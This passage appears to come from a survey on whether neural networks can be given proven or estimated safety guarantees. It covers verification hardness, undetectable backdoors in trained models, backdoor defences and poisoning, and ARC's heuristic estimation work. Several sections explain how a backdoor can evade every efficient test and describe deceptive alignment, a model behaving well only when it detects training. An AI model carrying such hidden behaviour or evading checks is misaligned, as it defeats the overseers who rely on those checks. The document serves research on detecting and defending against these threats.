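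This would help with premise 2 more directly than a change in how researchers fit descriptions, because it removes part of the residual instead of measuring it. But simpler networks tend to perform worse, as image classifiers did under certified training. A guarantee for a sparse network also doesn't cover a more capable dense one. If people study the sparse network but deploy the dense one, the sparse network is another stand-in, and someone has to bound the gap between the two.

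Retraining only the stand-in takes less compute, though it doesn't make GPT-2 itself any simpler. Ladner and Althoff found that even low-rank updates, which change a model's weights in only a few directions, narrowed the certified gap for one of GPT-2's autoencoders.

### Average effects and rare dangers

Almost all of this evidence concerns average performance on ordinary text or a fixed set of tests. It shows that the residual affects typical predictions, so the residual can't be dismissed as harmless noise. None of these studies looked for rare dangerous behaviour in the residual, so they don't show that it contains any, and it might mostly improve spelling and punctuation.

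An average over a sample can't rule out such a behaviour either. If a trigger appears once in a million tokens, a random sample of 247,000 activations, the number Engels and colleagues used, has a 78% chance of not including it.

The direction of the error also matters, because an upper limit on harm fails only when the description predicts less harm than the network causes. Developers usually fine-tune a model late in training to refuse harmful requests. If a description misses this change, it predicts too much harm, which makes the bound useless but not false. If it misses harmful behavior that the model learned during the same fine-tuning, the bound can be false. The experiments on small singular values suggest that changes from fine-tuning could be among the discarded patterns, but they measured accuracy on a whole set of questions, not a rare response.

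Researchers could test this more directly by training a model to misbehave on a rare trigger, fitting a description without any examples of the trigger, and checking whether the description predicts the misbehaviour. A failed prediction would show that the residual can carry a rare dangerous behaviour. Even if the prediction succeeded, the description could still miss a trigger that nobody planted.

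## Do complexity theory and cryptography rule such guarantees out?

Nobody has found an efficient way to bound the residual in a large network. Several theorems show that no method can do this efficiently for every network, under assumptions that most computer scientists accept. A malicious developer can hide behaviour in some networks so well that no efficient test detects it. These theorems don't rule out a proof about one particular network. Their relevance in practice depends largely on whether their assumptions fit the networks people use.

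### Logic puzzles written as networks

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that could verify every such network in polynomial time (time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size) could also be used to solve a large class of scheduling problems, logic puzzles and other tasks in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

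Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found and repaired errors in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). For example, one part of the original construction should have rejected inputs that weren't close to 0 or 1, but it accepted 0.5.

The repaired proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take two statements, A and B, and three clauses: "A or B", "not A or B", and "not A or not B". The puzzle is whether A and B can be true or false in a way that makes every clause true. The corresponding network has inputs a and b between 0 and 1 and computes

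y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1),

where each absolute value |z| is ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The first two terms add up to 1 only if a and b are each exactly 0 (false) or 1 (true). Each of the other terms then subtracts 1 if its clause is false. For instance, ReLU(a − b) is 1 when A is true and B is false, which breaks the second clause.

So y reaches 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Here y reaches 1 at a = 0 and b = 1, so the specification "y stays below 1" is false. If we add the clause "A or not B" by subtracting ReLU(b − a), the puzzle has no solution, y never rises above 0, and the specification is true. A verifier that was fast for every network would therefore be a fast solver for all such puzzles, which are NP-hard when each clause has three statements.

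Simple networks can still be hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, for networks whose weights and constants take only three different values, and for networks in which each neuron reads at most two others. Training a network to be sparse therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be easy to verify. However, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time.

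Sälzer and Lange show that every false specification of this kind has a counterexample short enough to check quickly. If every true specification had a similarly short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt. If they are right, some true specifications have no short proof, so even a perfect explanation of the network would not lead to one.

### Transformers and arbitrary programs

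Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask a similar question in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. They study encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and return a single number, and ask whether any text makes the output 1. For example, to verify that a spam filter never accepts a message with certain features, one would search for a message with those features that it accepts. The answer depends on the lengths of the texts and the precision of the arithmetic.

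| Texts | Arithmetic | Can one program decide every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | Exact | No |
| Any length | Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | No |
| Any length | Fixed number of bits | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Up to a stated length | Any that a computer can carry out | Yes, but NP-hard or worse |

NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution even if P = NP. The "no" entries are for a class of encoders that theorists often study, and the third row allows any encoding of word positions. Sälzer and colleagues chose encoders because adding a decoder lets a transformer compute even more, which makes nearly all such questions undecidable unless length or precision is limited.

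Deployed language models have a maximum text length and a fixed number of bits, so the undecidability theorems do not apply to questions about a single run. In principle, one could answer such questions by running the model on every possible text, but there are far too many texts to do this in practice.

Undecidability is more relevant to AI systems that write and run their own programs. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether what they compute has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, take any program P and write a new one that runs P silently and then prints a password. The new program prints the password only if P finishes. A program that could always tell whether another program prints the password could also tell whether any program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for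 all programs.

Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it finishes, but in 1949 he proved that his own factorial routine always does. The results are compatible because the second concerns only one program. Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't apply to an AI system that always stops after a million steps.

### Searching for small circuits

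A conditional bound needs a description of the network, and finding the smallest one can be harder than verification. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies networks like the feedforward layers of transformers. It calls a circuit sufficient for an input if deleting every neuron outside the circuit leaves the network's answer on that input unchanged.

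For one input, deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed circuit can be checked quickly. If the circuit must agree with the network on every input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit requires reasoning about all inputs. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. Under the usual assumptions, no efficient method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

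A more modest goal is feasible. For a given input, an algorithm can delete neurons one at a time until the network's answer changes, then restore the last one. The resulting circuit gives the original answer and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, but it may also contain many useless ones. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal and suspect that popular automated methods succeed mainly at finding these. They think this partly explains why simplified models can match a network on test inputs but fail on others, as in Friedman and colleagues' experiments.

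A conditional bound requires a circuit that is small enough to analyse and has a proven gap over the whole input set. The circuit doesn't have to be the smallest, so the hardness of finding the smallest one doesn't rule out such bounds. An efficient search on a few inputs isn't enough to provide them, because the gap must be proven for every input in the set.

Even a simple description can be hard to prove things about. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) shows that some short questions about decision trees, which people often regard as among the most interpretable models, are NP-hard. One such question involves cases whose classification stays the same when any single feature changes. So premise 1 of a conditional bound, which concerns only the description, can be intractable by itself.

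### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

The results so far concern the hardest networks in a class. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a result about networks that look entirely normal. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

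They prove two main results:

- **If the bank can only run the classifier**, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test finds even one input on which the new version differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **If the bank also has the weights and training data**, the company can still hide a backdoor in certain simple models, including networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It follows the normal training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honest network, assuming that certain problems about lattices or random graphs are hard.

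The second result doesn't cover transformers trained in the usual way. Where it does apply, it limits what efficient verifiers can certify. Suppose a training algorithm always produces networks whose answers can't be flipped by small changes to the input, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output. A sound verifier would never certify a backdoored network. If an efficient one certified 30% of the honestly trained networks, its verdicts would distinguish the two kinds, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. So an efficient, sound verifier must also fail to certify almost all the honestly trained networks.

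The same reasoning applies to effective descriptions. If an efficient method always found a description that exposed the backdoor, and never reported a backdoor in an honest network, then running it and reading the description would be an efficient test for backdoors, which can't exist. A conditional bound has the same problem as a direct one, because a proof that small changes can't flip the answer would also reveal which networks are honest.

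A short description exists here, but it is hard to find. Anyone with the secret key can demonstrate the backdoor by changing an application and running the classifier on it. By contrast, when a true specification has no short proof, there is nothing useful to find.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that don't require detection. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company ran the training algorithm correctly. This would take the company much more computation than training alone, and it helps less if the bank relies on the company's expertise to choose the method. The bank could also train the network a little more, but backdoors of the first type can survive this. Or it could add random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's changes to an input can be.

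### Catching a backdoor when someone uses it

It may be easier to recognise a trigger when it arrives than to find it in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from ARC, define this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a normal function f, which answers yes or no.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from the distribution.
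3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which gives the opposite answer to f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the two cases look the same, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the attacker's class of functions, the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every combination of answers. The defender samples answers from the suspicious function, trains several new functions on them, and takes a vote among them on the input. If ε is small, the samples rarely include inputs where f and f* differ, so the vote usually gives f's answer. This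 defence is efficient for classes that are efficient to learn.

However, if the attacker can use any logic circuit of polynomial size, no efficient defence works. This result assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. The obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs are similar in size and behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

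Decision trees have a much simpler defence. Suppose that f and f* are trees with at most 1,000 leaves, that every input is a random string of bits, and that ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf after p questions in f and after q questions in f*, then at least one input in 2^(p+q) reaches both leaves. The two trees disagree on all these inputs, so p + q must be at least 60. But a random trigger has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching depth 30 in f, because f has at most 1,000 leaves and each leaf at depth 30 or deeper receives at most one input in 2³⁰. The trigger almost certainly goes deeper than 30 in f*, so the defender can flag any input that reaches depth 30 in f*.

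Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the mechanism that produced the answer. They would like similar defences for neural networks, but looking for components that do something unusual may not be enough. Thomas Read found a pair of logical formulas that differ on only one input, the backdoor trigger. Every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no single gate does anything rare when the trigger arrives.

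Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are absent. The analogy is imperfect because the deceptive behaviour comes from training itself, not from someone picking a random trigger. A defence that trains new functions might therefore reproduce the problem it is supposed to detect.

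### Backdoors learned from examples

Many attackers can't choose the weights or the random numbers, but they can slip examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this limits how well they can hide a backdoor. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and affects training only through the examples' labels. Training can then install the backdoor only by learning the rule from those examples, so it fails if the rule is too hard to learn. If it succeeds, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well.

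Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both did no better than chance with a rule of the same form that was cryptographically hard to learn.

This is consistent with the earlier theorems, because the company in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper tampers with the random numbers and the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' paper chooses the function directly. In practice, the defender still has to get correctly labelled triggers before an attack. Even then, the reconstructed rule is accurate only on average, and the theorem doesn't cover detecting or removing backdoors.

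### "No Certificate for Alignment"

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues much more broadly that no verification procedure can have all three of the following properties when alignment concerns an open-ended set of inputs: soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), completeness (it certifies every aligned one) and tractability (it runs in polynomial time).

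The first of the two arguments combines the results on NP-hardness and undecidability. A sound and complete procedure for all ReLU networks can't be tractable unless P = NP, and no such procedure exists for systems that can run arbitrary programs. Agarwal accepts that language models with a fixed maximum text length and finite precision can't run arbitrary programs, so for them this argument adds nothing to the known worst-case hardness.

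The other argument is that a tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs, so a misaligned system could behave well on all of them. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when x is greater than a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The versions with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only when 0.04 < x ≤ 0.06, so tests outside that range can't distinguish them.

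This is a valid argument against testing, but a verifier can also read the weights. Here the only weight is θ, so comparing it with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal also claims that this second barrier would remain even if P = NP. But Sälzer and Lange's result implies that if P = NP, a sound, complete and tractable verifier exists for ReLU networks with specifications made of linear inequalities, even with no limits on the inputs.

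Agarwal's own experiment includes proofs about infinitely many inputs. It used a network with 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval propagation proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of that region and was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. The inconclusive results could come from loose intervals. They could also come from actual violations, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of points. Neither explanation would show that proofs need infinitely many tests.

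Developers also do not need a complete verifier. A verifier that fails on most aligned systems could still prove a specification for the one system a developer wants to deploy, and the developer could retrain the system and try again if the first attempt failed.

Agarwal's list of achievable guarantees is still useful without the second theorem:

- Sound and complete verification that may take exponential time, for components such as small controllers.
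- Sound and fast verification on a bounded set of inputs. Agarwal thinks that making sure this set covers the inputs in deployment is harder than the verification itself.
- Statistical assurance from tests, with a limited probability of certifying a misaligned system. Calibrating that probability requires a true measure of alignment, which nobody has.

### Whether training produces hard networks

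The hardness theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. Programs for solving logic puzzles often work well despite NP-hardness, and so do verifiers on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Adolfi and colleagues interpret the experiments so far as evidence against a structure that makes circuits easy to find. No theorem shows that training a large model produces a network that is easy to verify.

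Developers could make this more likely by training for verifiability. Certified training already does this for small image classifiers, though it lowers their accuracy somewhat. The theorems suggest limiting the number of ReLUs that can switch on or off within the input set, since sparse or shallow networks can still be hard to verify. Nobody has proved that a network as capable as a large language model can satisfy such a limit.

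A developer also has information that a finished network doesn't reveal. In Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated construction, anyone with the original secret key could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training data and the whole training process might help in a similar way. A developer could also try to build an explanation during training instead of recovering it from the final weights. Nobody has proved that the training process contains enough information to expose a hidden behaviour, or that a developer could extract it with a realistic amount of computation. Someone who receives a model from an untrusted company would also need proof that the company's training records are genuine.

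## Can estimates that are not proofs do the same job?

A proof about a network derives its conclusion from the weights and guarantees that the conclusion is true. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, wants to derive conclusions from the weights without requiring that guarantee. Its methods calculate a number from a network's structure, such as the probability of a catastrophic output, under default assumptions that may turn out to be wrong. The result is a heuristic estimate, which anyone can revise by pointing out structure that the assumptions leave out.

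Estimates avoid the main drawback of proofs, which must allow for the worst case at every step. In Max-of-K, for example, the true value of one shift is 1.85. A quick proof could only show that it is at most 43, while treating the structureless leftovers as random numbers gives an estimate of 1.31. The estimate is much closer, but it is too low, whereas a sound upper bound is never below the true value.

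### The presumption of independence

The basic default assumption, from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), is that two quantities are independent unless there is a known reason why they aren't. The mean of their product is then the product of their means.

Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about primes. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we assume that N and N + 2 are independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², which predicts about 6,200 such pairs below one million. But the two numbers aren't independent, since if one is odd, so is the other. Allowing for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and the other primes raises the prediction to about 8,200, and the actual count is 8,169. The same reasoning predicts that there are infinitely many pairs, but nobody has proved this.

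The presumption can fail in the same way in a circuit. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example "(A and B) and (B and C)", where A, B and C are random bits. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the presumption gives 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because B appears in both brackets. If someone points this out, the estimator can use that explanation to correct its answer.

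ARC also gives a much higher-stakes example, in which an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results would take about three million runs in total.

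The method needs so few samples only because it assumes the three conditions are independent. If one input in a billion makes all three true, the probability of a catastrophe is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Three million random inputs have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input, so sampling would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

### Passing a distribution through a network

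To apply this idea to a neural network, ARC starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. Covariance propagation treats a layer's activations as Gaussian and describes them by their means and covariances. Cumulant propagation adds further summary numbers called higher cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures how lopsided the distribution is. Every cumulant after the second is zero for a Gaussian, so the added cumulants measure how far a layer is from Gaussian.

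The two-input network from the section on verifiers shows how this works. We let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and add one more ReLU at the end:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = ReLU(y − 2).

The observable is the mean output over random inputs. Covariance propagation estimates it as follows:

1. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 2. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, and since they are Gaussian, this makes them independent.
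2. After the ReLU, each has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68.
3. Their sum y therefore has a mean of 1.13 and a variance of 1.36.
4. If z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of ReLU(z) is μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative version. For y − 2, μ is −0.87 and σ is 1.17, so the estimate is 0.154.

The true mean is 0.202. The first three steps are exact, so the whole error comes from treating y as Gaussian in the last step. But y is never negative and has a long upper tail, which gives it a third cumulant of 1.85. Correcting for this raises the estimate by 0.051 to 0.205. Random sampling would need about 50,000 runs to get a typical error this small.

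The computation needed to calculate cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 covariances and almost 17 million third-order cumulants, counting every ordering of the neurons. An estimator therefore has to stop at some order, and *Competing with sampling* explains that this order depends on the accuracy required.

### The matching sampling principle

For years ARC had no standard for when an estimate is good enough, but it now compares its methods with random sampling. If we run a network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs, the squared error is typically ε² times the output's variance. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation.

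The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimator can always do at least as well by reasoning from structure. For any architecture there should be an estimator, and for any weights there should be an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights. With this explanation, the estimator should meet three conditions for every ε:

- **Running time.** It takes at most a constant times the computation needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
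- **Squared error.** Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, on average over random contexts.
- **Mechanistic.** It derives the estimate from the network's structure.

If the estimator only had to calculate one average, the explanation could contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits each input into a context c and a remainder x, and requires an estimate of the average over x for a randomly chosen c. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for all the contexts, so it has to contain something more general about the network.

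Suppose a circuit reads 100 random bits, but only the first ten affect its output, which is 1 for 49% of the combinations of those ten. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator could check all 1,024 combinations of the first ten. ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. They may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because only the estimator has to use them.

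The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's own view of the programme, instead offers the rule that an estimator should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, there is reason to expect an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would use the observed outputs for those 100 inputs and keep the original expectation of 0 for the rest.

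If the network always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is very inaccurate. ARC answers that the pattern must then have a reason, which an explanation could include. The rule is meant to protect against a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it, because its behaviour in tests is then a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm tracks the training process and builds the explanation as the weights develop. The algorithm is allowed about as much computation as training uses. ARC considers doubling the computation a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

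Sampling is useless for measuring the risk of rare catastrophes, so an estimator that only matched sampling would be useless for this too. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

### From language models to random networks

In some of ARC's early experiments, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2025) estimated how often a small transformer language model would output a particular rare token when its inputs came from a precisely defined distribution. One of their methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Another fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, even though it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*,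 Hilton reports that the methods using the model's internals still beat ordinary sampling.

ARC then moved to simpler problems where it could prove something. In one, the estimator is given k random directions in n-dimensional space and must calculate the chance that a random point lies on the positive side of all of them. This is equivalent to calculating how often a random one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. With two directions, the presumption of independence gives 1/4, but if the directions are 60 degrees apart, the correct answer is 1/3. ARC's algorithm adds one direction at a time and keeps the best simple polynomial approximation to the region defined so far. ARC says the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice.

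The strongest published result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of weights and non-linear functions without attention. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for MLPs with random Gaussian weights, cumulant propagation can estimate the expected output in fewer operations than sampling. For a network of width n, sampling takes about n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of order ε². The paper's best algorithm takes about n/ε², so it is n times faster, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, a width that grows without limit, polynomial non-linear functions and an ε² no larger than about 1/n².

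The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs, whereas the theorems about the Gaussian limit fix an input and average over the weights. Wu and colleagues average over random weights only afterwards, when they compute the mean squared error across many networks.

The algorithm needs to treat terms in which a neuron appears more than once as a separate case. Its formulas contain powers of the correlations between neurons. In a layer of 256 neurons, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√256, or 0.06. The cube of that is only 0.0002, so the algorithm can safely drop the higher powers. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and so is every power of it, so those terms can't be dropped. When Wu and colleagues left out this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

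Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with a width of 256. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method became worse than sampling when it included fourth-order cumulants. They conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant. The method's advantage is smaller when measured by running time than by the amount of arithmetic, because their current code spends most of its time on minor operations.

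The method is most useful for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. With the computation needed for 5,695 random samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once that probability falls below one in 5,695. For probabilities 100 times lower than that, their method still had a typical relative error below 30%. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to about one in 50 million.

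All these networks are untrained, but Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the student's weights stop being random as it learns.

ARC has also studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and training changes only the second. Even for this network, ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work, because the second layer's weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and includes the coefficients in the explanation. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series, and in 2025 ARC could do this only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks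 as an open problem in 2026.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to the public with at least $100,000 in prizes, in partnership with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Participants write a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean of each neuron in the last layer over Gaussian inputs. The program has a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. Its score is its squared error times the fraction of the budget it used, with any fraction below half counted as half. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but ARC expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

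In Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the compute budget was enough to run each one about 65,000 times. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Many of the leading ones ran the network on a fixed set of inputs spread evenly in all directions, which leaves less to chance than random draws. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such entry. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's unofficial survey written with the help of a language model, covers several others.

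| Method | Score (lower is better) | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Evenly spread inputs (skye_nygaard) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 times better |
| Evenly spread inputs with a cumulant-based correction (Team Puffi) | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.1 times better |
| Cumulant-based estimate alone (Team Puffi) | 16.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 times worse |

These scores come from the public leaderboard, and AIcrowd was still re-running the entries on new networks when it launched Phase 2. In Team Puffi's combined method, the cumulant-based correction reduced the squared error by 17.6%, so reasoning from structure helped, but most of the accuracy came from running the network.

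The mechanistic methods were less accurate on deep networks. The conjectured limit on their error depends on (L/n)^K, and the ratio of depth to width, L/n, was 1/8 in Phase 1. For Phase 2 the organisers chose wider, shallower networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which lowers L/n to 1/64. With third-order cumulants, this would make the conjectured limit 512 times smaller. One participant reports a squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ on these networks, using a method that tracks the third cumulant and part of the fourth. The budget again allows about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would have an error about 30 times as large if the outputs vary about as much as in Phase 1. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd is due to announce the winners in November.

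Phase 1 doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle is about what is possible, not what participants can find in a few weeks. It poses more of a problem for a broader conjecture, which Wu and colleagues repeat, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure. On deep networks, such a method would also have to match estimation with evenly spread inputs, and the published attempts fall well short of that.

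The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768, so its L/n is also 1/64. For a language model, trained weights are probably a bigger obstacle than depth.

### Does every surprising pattern have an explanation?

ARC's programme relies on the no-coincidence principle, a philosophical claim that if a calculation has a result that would be extremely improbable by chance, there is a structural reason for it. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this with reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. A reversible circuit on five bits shuffles 32 inputs. If it acted like a random shuffle, it would return every input unchanged with a probability of 1/32!, or about one in 2.6 × 10³⁵. Anyone who finds a circuit that does this should therefore suspect a structural reason, such as its second half undoing its first.

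The computational no-coincidence conjecture turns this into a precise statement. Take a reversible circuit on 3n bits, and call an input a match if both the input and its output end in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a chance of one in 1,024 of being a match. A typical circuit should therefore have about 1,000 matches, and the chance of having none is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program with two properties:

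- If a circuit has no matches, some short explanation makes the program accept it.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes the program accept them.

The explanation only has to show that the circuit is special in a way that almost no random circuit is. It doesn't have to prove that the circuit has no matches, because the program is allowed to wrongly accept some circuits that have them. This matters because some true statements probably have no short proof.

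Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, suggest a version for neural networks. To call a pattern a coincidence, one needs networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent when the weights are random. They find that wide networks have this property only if the activation function has a mean of zero under a Gaussian distribution. An ordinary ReLU has a mean of 0.40, so two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer. Subtracting 0.40 from the ReLU removes this correlation. Their result gives a good setting for testing the conjecture, but it isn't evidence that it is true.

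There is little evidence that people can find and use such explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which someone identifies structure and feeds it to an estimator. It adds that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

### What an estimate leaves open

A sound verifier may return no result, but any proof it returns is correct. A heuristic estimator always returns an estimate, and the reader cannot tell from the estimate whether one of its assumptions has failed. In the example of the three conditions, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸ whether the conditions are independent or share a common trigger.

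People can also misjudge how well their estimators work. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a Phase 1 participant describes putting most of their effort into an analytic estimator, partly because they misread a table and thought it was beating sampling. The official scorer showed that plain sampling was 4.4 times better. A competition can expose such a mistake when the correct answer is known, but there is no known probability to check an estimate against for an event that happens once in 10¹⁸ runs.

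The theorem about random networks gives limited reassurance about any particular network. If the squared error averages ε² over random weights, Markov's inequality allows up to 1% of networks to have an error of at least 10ε. Trained weights aren't chosen at random and might well fall in that 1%. An error bound for a trained network would have to come from a "train and explain" theorem that covers the actual training algorithm, and even that bound would be an average over random seeds.

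ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation. It argues that a theorem about the explaining algorithm would already limit the average error, and that some useful explanations can't be checked quickly. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random settings of a model's weights and keeps those whose average output is furthest from what their structure suggests. An explaining algorithm that tracks the training can report this discrepancy but has no short way to demonstrate it. ARC estimates that requiring checkable explanations would mean multiplying the estimator's allowed time by the number of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion times as much.

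The argument is reasonable for a developer who runs both algorithms. It doesn't help someone, such as the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, who receives a model and its explanation from a company they don't trust. A false explanation could make a backdoored model look safe, and the estimator wouldn't detect that it was false.

Finally, the estimate is an average over a distribution of inputs, and an attacker's inputs may come from a very different distribution. ARC's plan deals with this by using one optimiser to adjust the distribution to maximise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and another to train the model to minimise it. The distribution may even include inputs that nobody knows how to produce. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers could not supply those factors,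 but an estimator that works with distributions might still account for them.

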